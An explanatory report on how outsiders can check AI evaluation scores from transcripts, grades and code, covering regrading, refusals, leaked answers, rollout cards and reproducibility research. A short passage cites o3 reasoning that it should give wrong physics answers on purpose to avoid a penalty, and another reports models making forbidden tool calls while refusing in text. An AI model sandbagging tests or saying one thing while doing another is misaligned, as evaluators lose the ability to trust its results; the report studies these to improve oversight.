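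ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing different companies' models, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's own features. It documents both in a public testing repository and labels each score with its harness. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many comparisons, including TNW's own launch coverage, dropped the labels and set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Readers could not have found that mismatch from the scoring script alone.

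## What do raw data add, with and without the code?

Suppose the developer in the invented example now publishes all 460 transcripts and their grades but keeps its scripts private. Outsiders can count the runs, read them and regrade them. But they have to write their own analysis, and if it disagrees with the model card, they may not be able to tell why.

### Recounting the score and its margin

The quickest check is to count the runs and passes. The records should contain ten runs for each of the 46 items, and 193 of the 460 runs should be passes. If the totals differ, runs are missing or the developer used a different set of items. Evaluators do report results on different sets of items under one test name. For example, *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers 484 of the 500 problems in the coding test of that name, the ones Epoch could validate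 on its own infrastructure.

The grades also settle the margin of error, which a reader of the card alone could only guess at. The checker computes the success rate on each item and then the standard deviation s of those rates. For m items, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × s / √m

If the 46 rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the margin is 1.96 × 35 / √46, or 10.1 points. The interval then runs from 31.9% to 52.1%, which includes the danger threshold of 50%. The developer's margin of 4.5 points was too narrow, and its conclusion no longer follows. Finding this error doesn't require reading any transcripts. A reader can also compute pass@5 or any other summary of the ten attempts from the same 46 rates.

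A list of individual scores is similarly useful in a human uplift study. For Anthropic's trial on planning a biological attack, it would let readers determine what the "±" means.

### Reading the transcripts

A checker who can't read everything needs to know how many transcripts are enough. Suppose a share p of them contains a fault, and a reader notices the fault with probability q. The chance of noticing no fault in n random transcripts is (1 − pq)ⁿ. With p = 5% and q = 80%, this chance drops below 5% at 74 transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) recommends about 75 transcripts for human readers and about 120 for AI scanners, which it assumes catch only half of the faults.

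These numbers depend on the transcripts being independent. In the invented example they aren't, because a wrong answer key affects all ten runs of an item. A checker looking for flawed items should therefore read at least one run of each of the 46 items before reading a second run of any.

Some evaluations now run to 100 million tokens (word fragments) or more per task, which makes scanners necessary. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four faults: answers the model could access, broken tools, tasks a model can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. The scanners also missed problems, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. The human reviewers who judged the final 742 transcripts could see the scanners' output,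 so the comparison with human judgement was not fully independent.

**Refusals** can look like ordinary failures. Mohl and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute audit of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model refused about 30% of its tasks by sending a refusal through the tool meant for answers. A grading script would record each refusal as a wrong answer. Kirgis and colleagues also describe soft refusals, where a model stops working on a task without explaining why. These are harder to identify because a model that has run out of ideas may do the same. In the invented example, the checker finds 60 clear refusals among the 267 failed runs.

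**Broken tools** turn up often in the largest public collection of this kind. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for six kinds of behaviour. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the model met at least one obstacle in the set-up, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

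The obstacles did not necessarily cause 40% of the failures. On two of the three benchmarks, models had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Kapoor and colleagues also hand-checked only a sample of the transcripts that the search had flagged, so they could estimate its false alarms but not how many cases it missed.

**Leaked answers** inflate scores. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the model found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. The most serious leak Kapoor and colleagues found was in the set-up for τ-Bench Airline, the customer service test. The benchmark's official repository included a ready-made prompt with worked examples taken from the test itself. They discovered this from the transcripts after finishing the runs, and discarded the results.

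A leak can also come from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5.2, on a problem based on Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a specifically named parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it, but the score showed only that the fix worked.

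**Signs that the model knew it was being tested** appear mainly in its reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and so should give wrong answers on purpose. They also describe o3 considering underperforming on a capability test, then answering honestly. The score in that second case was right, so only the transcript gives a reason to worry about the next test. The absence of such reasoning is weak evidence that the model was unaware of being tested, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

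### Regrading

Excluding the 60 refusals, the invented model answered and failed in 207 runs. The checker regrades a random sample of 60 of these failures and finds six correct answers that the grader had rejected. This suggests about 21 such errors among the 207, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 42. Seven would be enough to bring the score on attempted runs to 50%, so the checker regrades all 207 and finds 20. Correcting only the failures can only raise the score, so the checker also regrades the 193 passes and finds no errors.

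Regraders should not see the original grade. When Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, they gave their AI judges the prompt, the transcript, the model's submission and the reference answer, but withheld the recorded result. They treated tasks as suspicious if almost every model failed them or if stronger models did relatively worse on them, then checked each question by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

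Regraders also disagree with one another. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, compared two people and three AI passes that judged the same 28 cases by the same written rules. Each accepted between 15 and 26 cases, and all five agreed on only nine. An AI model had already flagged all 28 as likely matches, so few were easy to reject, which may have increased the disagreement. Even so, a checker who reports 20 grading errors should publish the 20 transcripts and the reason for each correction.

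The best-documented grading problem concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 from a pool of 1,699 problems, with three experts reviewing each one. OpenAI later had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Another team verified every issue the engineers raised.

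OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for additional features that weren't in the description. The other seven had assorted faults.

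The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. The audit supports a minimum of 82 faulty problems out of 500, or 16.4%. It also provided little evidence about the opposite error, where tests accept a poor solution. Kirgis and colleagues cite work which found that project maintainers would not merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

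The problems and tests were public, so anyone could have looked for these faults, but OpenAI knew where to look because it had the record of 64 runs per problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

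### Whether to count the refusals

The checker in the invented example now has four possible scores:

| | Refusals count as failures | Refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Original grades | 193/460 = 42.0% | 193/400 = 48.3% |
| Corrected grades | 213/460 = 46.3% | 213/400 = 53.3% |

The corrected grades are better than the original ones, so the result is either 46.3% or 53.3%. Only 53.3% is above the danger threshold of 50%, and that figure is correct only if refusals should be excluded.

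Excluding refused runs makes sense when the claim is about what the model is able to do, because a refused run gives no evidence about the model's skill and someone may get past the safeguards. If the claim is about what an ordinary user can get from the released product, refusals belong in the calculation, since they are real outcomes and often the intended ones. The developer in this invented example claims that its model lacks a dangerous skill, so 53.3% is closer to the figure it needs.

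Even then, excluding refusals can mislead if the model refuses some items more than others. If all 60 refusals came from the six hardest items, 53.3% would describe only the 40 easier ones. The model's score over all 460 runs would be 46.3% if it had attempted the 60 refused runs and failed them all, and 59.3% (273/460) if it had solved them all. To reach 50%, it would have to solve 17 of the 60, or 28%, which is well below its success rate on the runs it attempted. The checker can look up how the model did on other runs of the refused items, but the developer can get better evidence by repeating the refused runs on a version that doesn't refuse.

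If the spread between items stays about the same, the margin of error is still roughly 10 points, so the interval around 53.3% runs from about 43% to 63%. The records therefore show that the developer had no good basis for placing the model below the threshold, though they don't prove that it is above.

### Rescoring released runs

Choices like these change published results as well. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, took public records of earlier evaluations and scored them again under different rules, without running any model. ("Rollout" is another word for a run.)

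| Test | Rule that changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) and GPQA (science questions) | How the software runs the test or extracts the answer | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rule or AI judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing solutions count as failures or drop out | Gap between two systems shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-Bench | Grade the final database or the sequence of tool calls | 16.9 points |
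| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | Success means beating the median entry or winning gold | 34.2% falls to 13.3% |

The largest effect is the least surprising, since beating the median and winning gold are different achievements. The τ-Bench result is more troubling because both rules are reasonable ways to judge whether a customer service agent did its job, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models. The SWE-bench case is much like the refusals in the invented example. Both systems used the same model, but one submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 problems and the other for four, so excluding missing solutions favored the first. Masters and colleagues picked archives that supported at least two existing scoring rules, so the table shows how large the effects can be but not how common they are.

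They also inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. Most dropped these runs without showing how many, and some recorded them as ordinary failures.

Masters and colleagues propose a standard format, the rollout card, which has four parts:

- **The record of each run** covers the task, the environment, the model's actions, the results of its tool calls, the files it produced, timings and any failures. People can read it without the software that produced it.
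- **A register of scoring rules** names every rule behind a published score, with its code or version where available.
- **A list of omissions** for each score states which fields and runs the analysis used, which it filtered out and what it collapsed into a single figure.
- **A statement of scope** says whether the release is complete, redacted, restricted to approved readers, derived from the full records or limited to a description of them. If something is missing, it gives the reason.

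For the invented evaluation, the list of omissions would record that the score of 42.0% came from 460 runs and that the analysis counted 60 refusals as failures. A reader could calculate 48.3% from that entry alone. Finding the 20 grading errors would still require the transcripts. Masters and colleagues released 21 converted datasets and software that produces the format. Other evaluation frameworks can produce it too.

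### What partial records leave out

Developers can release something between a single score and a full transcript. Each reduction rules out particular checks:

| Release | Recount and item-level margin | Regrading | Refusals, broken tools, leaks | Test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per item | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grade per run | Yes | No | Only if labelled | No |
| Final answers with grades | Yes | The answer, not the method | Open refusals only | Rarely |
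| Summaries with grades | Yes | Unreliable | Only what the summary mentions | Only what the summary mentions |
| Transcripts without reasoning | Yes | Yes | Most | Only if the visible text mentions it |
| Full transcripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model wrote it down |

The checker in the invented example would have found the wider margin of 10.1 points from the item rates alone, but not the refusals or the 20 rejected answers. Unusual rates can still point to a problem. An item that every model fails, or that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, is probably worth checking.

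Final answers can be misleading when a model also acts through tools. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of GAP, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The written response was safe in 4,855 cases, but in 1,002 of those (20.6%) the model had made a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, it had visibly refused the request in its text. Releasing only the written responses would have made the model look safer than it was.

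Evidence on summaries is thinner. Mohl and colleagues cite a system that audits benchmarks automatically. With one model, full transcripts raised the share of known faults the system found on a scientific benchmark from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another benchmark, for which only summaries existed, the benefit was inconsistent. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarising. Summaries are still a problem, because the writer decides what matters and a checker is often looking for something the writer didn't notice.

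Shortening the reasoning mostly affects questions about intent. If the developer had cut o3's remark about the penalty for high scores, a reader would have seen a few wrong physics answers and attributed them to ignorance. The GPT-5.2 example would have looked like good engineering. A developer that shortens the reasoning should at least mark the cuts, because otherwise a reader may take the absence of a suspicious remark as evidence.

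### Data alone, and data with code

With the data alone, a checker can do an analysis that the developer never considered. Kirgis and colleagues used the τ-Bench transcripts to measure how often a persistent customer talked the model into breaking the airline's rules, which the benchmark's scoring script would not have helped them do. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older models, scored about the same on the standard measure, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

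The code becomes valuable when a fresh analysis disagrees with the published figure. In the invented example, a checker with only the data gets 53.3% instead of the card's 42.0%. Recounting shows that refusals explain part of the gap, but the 20 rejected answers are harder to explain. Perhaps all 20 give a volume in microlitres where the answer key uses millilitres, but the checker can only infer the grading rule from its results. With the grading script, the checker can see that it compares text without converting units, correct that line, and rerun the script on all 460 transcripts. The checker can also warn readers of any other evaluation that used the same grader.

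Grading code and prompts have caused real disagreements over evaluation scores. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. Kirgis and colleagues report that this led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Masters and colleagues describe an older case in which LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 with one group's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's on the same general knowledge test. The difference came from prompt wording and how the code extracted answers. Neither group published the prompts, outputs and grading inputs that would have let an outsider rescore the runs.

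Working without the code has one advantage. A checker who writes a new script may avoid mistakes that rerunning the developer's script would repeat. In Bronder's study, an independent script reproduced all the headline numbers but also revealed that the original script had missed some of the text it was supposed to check. When both data and code are available, it is therefore worth writing at least part of the analysis from scratch before opening the original.

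### A release with data, code and file hashes

Bronder's July 2026 study shows what a full release can look like. It tests how the design of an honesty test affects the result. A model plays a text adventure with a limited budget of moves and has to end by declaring the quest complete, unreachable or not yet decidable. The game software tracks the quest's true status, so no judge has to decide whether the declaration was false. An AI narrator describes events to the player, and an AI interpreter turns the player's prose into commands.

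One experiment added a sentence that explained how to win, and false declarations fell from 18 of 59 games to none of 58. Bronder points out that the records for each game make this result less dramatic. The player ended 43 games with a declaration without the sentence, but only 10 with it. Among those games, false declarations fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10.

The release has two parts. A public code repository contains the scripts, the decision rules, the human and AI judgements, and a list of file hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes). A separate research archive holds the complete game logs, 47 megabytes in compressed form. An outsider can check the study in four steps:

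1. Look up in the repository's history when Bronder recorded the decision rules.
2. Download the logs from the archive.
3. Compute their hashes and compare them with the published list.
4. Run the scripts on the logs and compare the output with the tables in the paper.

Some table entries are sums that no script prints directly, so a separate document explains how to calculate each of them.

Each log also records which version of the code produced it and whether that code contained unsaved changes. For one main experiment, Bronder recorded the rules 18 seconds before the run started, and the log shows that the run used that exact version, without changes. The log for the experiment with the added sentence shows unsaved changes, which outsiders would not otherwise have known about. Bronder thinks they were probably in an analysis script still under development, but an outsider can't confirm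 this.

The transcripts exposed an error that rerunning the scripts would have reproduced. In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the interpreter recorded that the player had halted and declared the quest complete with 75% confidence. Bronder then examined all 256 games in that series recorded as ending with a declaration. The player had made the declaration in 245 of them, the interpreter had supplied it in eight, and three were unclear. Excluding the latter 11 games moved one of the three narrator styles from a tie for first to last in its rate of confident declarations, although the study's main findings still held.

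Two figures from earlier drafts also failed to reproduce, and Bronder replaced them. The checks described in the paper were internal, and AI models, including some from the same family as the one that led the analysis, did much of the work. The release makes an outside check possible, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Selected, incomplete or altered records

A developer can publish genuine transcripts and still mislead by choosing which ones. If it ran each item 15 times and published only ten of those runs, there would still be 460 files. Gaps in the run numbers or odd timestamps might reveal the selection, but the developer could renumber the files. Missing runs needn't indicate bad faith, because many common tools drop crashed runs without counting them. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a rollout card doesn't prevent selective reporting. A plan that fixes the number of runs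 in advance helps more. Bronder's plan for the final series called for 300 games, and the paper accounts for all 300.

Records can also be incomplete for practical reasons. Bronder withheld some game worlds so that future tests can use them. Masters and colleagues found that most public releases in this field contain only final outputs. Even the richer releases they reanalysed had gaps. The GAP records, for example, lack the full environment behind the tool calls, so a reader can see that a model made a forbidden call but not everything it was responding to.

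Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the files since the developer published the list, but they don't show whether anyone changed them before that. Before computing the hashes, a developer could alter a grade or delete a paragraph of reasoning in minutes. Bronder's argument that faking the order of events would have meant inventing logs of many hours and millions of tokens is fair, but it applies only to wholesale forgery. A checker can catch an altered grade by regrading the transcript, but if the developer altered the transcript, the checker has no original to compare it with.

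## How often do published results survive a check at each level?

The best comparison of success rates at different levels of access comes from Miske and colleagues. They took a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. According to their accepted manuscript, they obtained both data and code for 20.3% of the papers, only data for 4.0%, only code for 4.0% and neither for 71.7%. For another 37 papers, they could rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

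### Reproduction rates with different materials

Analysts checked 553 claims from 145 papers. They counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic they compared, such as the sample size, the effect and the p-value, matched the published one. An approximate match allowed differences of up to 15%, or 0.05 for p-values. Each paper has the same weight however many claims it contains, so a paper with only some claims reproduced adds a fraction to the totals.

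| Material available | Papers | Precise match (95% interval) | Precise or approximate match (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% (66.4–82.6%) | 88.1% (81.4–94.6%) |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% (25.5–63.0%) | 72.9% (54.8–89.4%) |
| Dataset rebuilt from source data | 39.7 | 11.0% (3.2–20.6%) | 38.1% (24.2–52.4%) |
| All | 145 | 52.6% (44.7–59.9%) | 72.1% (64.5–79.0%) |

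When the analysts had both data and code, they reproduced 62.6% of papers by doing little more than running the code. The other papers took more work or failed to reproduce.

Precise matches were 32 percentage points more common with data and code than with data alone (roughly 11 to 52 points, calculated from the published intervals). If approximate matches count too, the difference shrinks to 15 points, with an interval from about −3 to 34, so it could be due to chance. Analysts without the code often got close to the published figure but did not match it precisely.

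An approximate match may not be good enough for a safety evaluation. In the invented example, a checker who drops the 60 refusals gets 48.3% instead of 42.0%. That result is right at the 15% limit for an approximate match, even though the checker and the developer used different rules, and it is much closer to the 50% danger threshold.

### Whether the code explains the difference

Miske and colleagues did not assign materials to papers at random, and authors who share their code may also be more careful. A fairer test would give the same papers to two groups of analysts and let only one group, chosen at random, see the code.

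Differences between fields may also explain part of the gap. The precise match rate was 65.1% in political science and 67.2% in economics, but 38.2% in the other four fields combined. Authors in those two fields also shared their data much more often.

Papers matched precisely more often when the journal required data sharing. Among papers the analysts could test, the rate was 70.5% for journals that required data sharing, 71.9% for those that required both data and code, and 40.3% for those with neither requirement and no reproducibility checks of their own. Miske and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. In 2018, 77.8% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of these policies, compared with 6.8% of the others, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of a policy from the usual practices of a field.

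The data-only rate is based on about 22 papers, so one more success or failure would move it by about 4.5 percentage points. For the rebuilt datasets, the analysts had to prepare the data and write new code, so the 11.0% rate doesn't show the effect of missing data alone. The study has no separate rate for papers with only code.

A failed reproduction doesn't prove the published result is wrong. The analyst may have made a mistake, used different software or misread an incomplete description. Some of the gap between 75.0% and 43.2% probably comes from correctly reported results that nobody could reproduce from the text.

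The reproduction rate depends even more on the choice of denominator than on the code. Analysts at least approximately reproduced 72% of the papers they tested, but the reproduced papers made up only about 17% of the 600 in the sample. The 72% figure is a better guide to how accurately authors report their results, if the tested papers resemble the rest, while the 17% figure measures how much of the sample outsiders confirmed.

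### Errors and choices that a reproduction misses

Running the original code on the original data repeats any mistake in the code. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found that more than 85% of published claims were computationally reproducible. They sampled 110 articles from 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams checking the articles also chose most of them, so the rate may be near the upper limit for these fields.

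Yet Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. If 85% of the studies reproduced and 25% contained errors, at least 10% reproduced despite containing errors. Not every error changed a conclusion, but the serious ones included large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabelled treatment variable. The true share of studies with errors is probably higher, since many authors left out the raw data or the code that cleaned them. Some teams also rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. In 23 such attempts, they found major differences for three studies and minor differences for ten.

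The teams then tried other reasonable analyses of the same data. Of the results that were originally statistically significant, 72% remained significant in the same direction. The rate depended on what the team changed:

- **Control variables:** 78% of 973 results held.
- **The sample**, for example by excluding outliers: 64% of 966 held.
- **The outcome measure:** 45% of 96 held.

Evaluators of AI models make similar choices when they exclude refusals or report pass@5 instead of pass@1. The percentages may not apply to AI, but they are a good reason to test these choices first.

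Robustness did not correlate with data availability, but nearly all the articles came with cleaned data and code, so this comparison can't show what happens when authors share nothing. Sharing more material lets other people check a result's robustness but doesn't increase it.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* provides the clearest evidence that a reproducible result can still depend on the analyst. The project excluded studies whose results it had failed to reproduce in an initial screening. Analysts then produced 504 reanalyses of 100 claims, each choosing the method they thought best. Of the reanalyses whose effect sizes could be compared with the original, only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of it, and 57% came within 0.2.

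Conclusions held up better than effect sizes. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found a null or inconclusive result in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. Every analyst reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80 claims.

Most claims had only five new analysts, who knew the published result and may have let it influence them. The outcome may also depend on who does the checking. Brodeur and colleagues found that more experienced teams reported lower robustness, although self-rated expertise made no visible difference in the project with 100 claims. So if one outsider tries one alternative analysis and gets the same answer, that doesn't show the result is robust.

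### Results with new data

Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims on new data and found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 of them (55.1%, 95% interval 49.2–60.9%). When each paper has equal weight, the rate is 49.3% (43.8–54.7%). The median study had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples don't explain most of the failures. Effects were usually smaller in the new data, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

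Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results, so some decline was likely even if the original authors did nothing wrong. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures of success.

When Brodeur's teams added new data, such as later waves of the same survey, 87% of 370 significant results held. This is much higher than Tyner's rate, possibly because a later wave of a survey resembles the original data more closely than a new experiment does. However, the two projects also covered different papers and periods.

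The rates for reproduction, robustness and replication come mostly from different sets of papers, so multiplying them would not give the share of results that would pass all three checks. Nor are the rates enough to determine how closely the checks are related. Kelly and colleagues describe the three properties as partly independent, which fits the high rate of disagreement among results that had already passed a reproduction screening.

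### How far the rates apply to AI evaluations

A benchmark score should be easier to reproduce than a typical social science result if the stored grades and original script are available. The script may only average 460 grades, while an economics paper can depend on many steps of data cleaning and a complicated statistical model. A 75% success rate would be poor for a calculation as simple as averaging grades.

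Without the raw data, AI evaluations are probably harder to check than these papers, because outsiders can't rebuild private transcripts. Rerunning the evaluation is a poor substitute, since a model's outputs vary and the developer may have retired the model. Kelly and colleagues point out that for closed models, repeatability depends on logs, prompts and metadata such as the model version and settings.

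The bias in AI safety evaluations may also run in a different direction from the bias in social science. Social scientists have tended to publish positive results, which helps explain why effects shrink on new data. A developer that wants to release a model has more reason to prefer a low score on a dangerous skill. If it chose the most reassuring of several defensible analyses, a new evaluation would tend to give a higher score.

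Human uplift studies are closer to the social sciences, since they also measure people and require decisions about whom to include. In the project with 100 claims, every analyst confirmed the original claim for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies.

### What researchers have measured in AI

Earlier research on reproducibility in AI often looked at documentation. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* describes a review by Gundersen and Kjensmo, who examined 400 papers from two AI conferences and found 325 suitable for their study. They judged that none was fully reproducible from its documentation, though there was evidence of improvement over time. They assessed only what the papers provided, so their finding can't be compared directly with the 75.0% from actual reproduction attempts.

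*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether scores might be contaminated in nine benchmark set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the project behind the 21,730 runs discussed earlier. For each set-up, the researchers asked whether a model could have seen the answers in training, looked them up during the test or received them from the test software. They rated each of these 27 routes as open, partly open, closed or unknown.

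The auditors rated none of the three routes to the answers as closed in any of the nine set-ups. Looking up answers during the test was possible in seven set-ups and partly possible in the other two. Leakage through the software was open in four, partly open in two and unknown in three. They rated training "partly open" in all nine because they couldn't establish whether the material was available before each model's training ended.

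An open route doesn't mean a model used it. Yang and colleagues confirmed actual leaks in four set-ups (AssistantBench, SciCode, τ-Bench Airline and an older version of USACO), all through the test software. They found no closed routes, partly because they set a demanding standard for "closed" and treated missing evidence as unknown. The judgments were also difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two reviewers agreed on 90 of 117 detailed questions, but on the type and status of leaks in only four of the nine set-ups.

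Yang and colleagues then tested whether models were more accurate on problems from SWE-bench Verified than on similar bug fixes from the same software projects. Each model had to name the files that the real fix had changed. GPT-4.1 included a correct file in its top three answers for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 23 percentage points, so the test was inconclusive.

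In another test, a script searched the models' answers for lines from the real fix. Human reviewers checked a sample and found five answers that reproduced the fix. The script had caught only one of these, and it had also flagged two answers that the reviewers rejected. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce fixes. Nobody could have checked the script like this without the stored answers. New runs might have produced different answers, even with the setting that minimises random variation, because Yang and colleagues had not fixed a random seed.

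Neither the conference review nor the leaderboard audit gives a reproduction rate for safety evaluations in model cards. To estimate one, researchers would need a random sample of published results and access to the records behind them, including records that developers would rather not share. If the true rate were near 75%, about 72 independent results would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Results from the same developer often share software and graders, so a real study would probably need more.

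## What do developers disclose now, and what does the law require?

The most detailed model cards of 2025 describe how the developer tested for dangerous capabilities and report summary scores, but leave out the transcripts and scripts needed to verify those scores. The main European and Californian rules don't require developers to publish this material, though under the European rules a regulator gets some of the raw data.

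### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What a card should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat in question, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, and one example item with a response |
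| Test construction and grading | Number and format of items, origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | Summary scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | Scores of human experts, or another point of comparison |
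| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, results that would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

A card earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for also giving all or most of the further details. Only information in the card counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

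The example item is the closest STREAM comes to calling for raw data. The developer can redact sensitive parts, but for full credit it has to say whether the example is typical of the test. Full credit also requires an example of the prompt given to a grading model. For the code that runs the test, a developer that used a public framework can just name the framework. STREAM doesn't call for the other items, the transcripts, the individual grades or the scripts.

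If the developer in the invented example rewrote its card to meet all 28 criteria, readers would learn that there were ten runs per item and that the model refused some items. They might still be unable to calculate the 48.3% score that excludes refusals, because McCaslin and colleagues suggest reporting the number of items with refusals, which doesn't show how many runs were refused.

The 20 correct answers that the grader rejected are even harder to notice. The developer has to state in the card whether it compared its grader with human experts and, if so, how well they agreed. Agreement is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. If experts had checked all 460 transcripts, they would have disagreed with the grader on 20 of them, and kappa would be 0.91, which most readers would consider excellent. But because all 20 errors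 go in the same direction, correcting them raises the score on attempted runs from 48.3% to 53.3%, which is above the danger threshold. The developer could reveal this problem without releasing any transcripts, by reporting separately how many passes and how many failures the experts overturned.

### What STREAM says about human uplift studies

The 28 criteria don't cover human uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues instead interviewed people who had run such studies and summarised their advice in an appendix.

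Much of the advice concerns the choice of task and participants. A two-day study may miss what people could learn in two months, and a harmless substitute for a pathogen may be easier or harder to work with than the real one. Some organisations recruit their own employees or people with security clearances, who may know more than the novices the study is supposed to represent. The appendix recommends that developers explain how they chose the task, how they recruited participants, what they mean by "novice" and which effects the study was large enough to detect.

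Other problems arise during the study. Participants in the control group may use AI tools at home or see AI answers in ordinary search results. Those in the AI group may barely use the model, or rely on it so much that they forget to search the internet. In a shared laboratory, one person can contaminate equipment and ruin someone else's samples. Training only the AI group to use the model can also teach those participants some biology, which would exaggerate the model's measured effect.

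An outsider could detect several of these problems from participant-level records. For example, search histories might show that someone in the control group had used a chatbot, and chat logs would show how much each person in the AI group had used the model. The appendix recommends monitoring for such violations and describing notable cases, but it doesn't recommend that developers share the records or the statistical scripts.

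It does refer developers to CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for clinical trials. The 2025 version asks researchers to state where and how others can obtain de-identified participant data and statistical code. A developer that followed CONSORT would therefore have to explain how others can get access, or say that it offers none.

### How three model cards compared with STREAM

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared OpenAI's model card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose cards from that spring that were among the most detailed of the time, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was.

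Two analysts independently assessed most of the chemical and biological benchmarks, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini card. All three authors then discussed the judgments, settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they accept that other reasonable readers might score some criteria differently.

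The comparison uses a total of 23 criteria, apparently because it counts alternatives such as human and automated grading only once. At least one card partly or fully met 16 of the 23, and eight were fully met somewhere. Individual evaluations did much worse:

| Model card | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 applicable |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 applicable |
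| Claude 4 | Best-documented evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented evaluations | 5 of 19 |

The developers often left out different details. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google's card gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards gave a human baseline.

Missing baselines can hide important information. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published sources. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts took a harder version.

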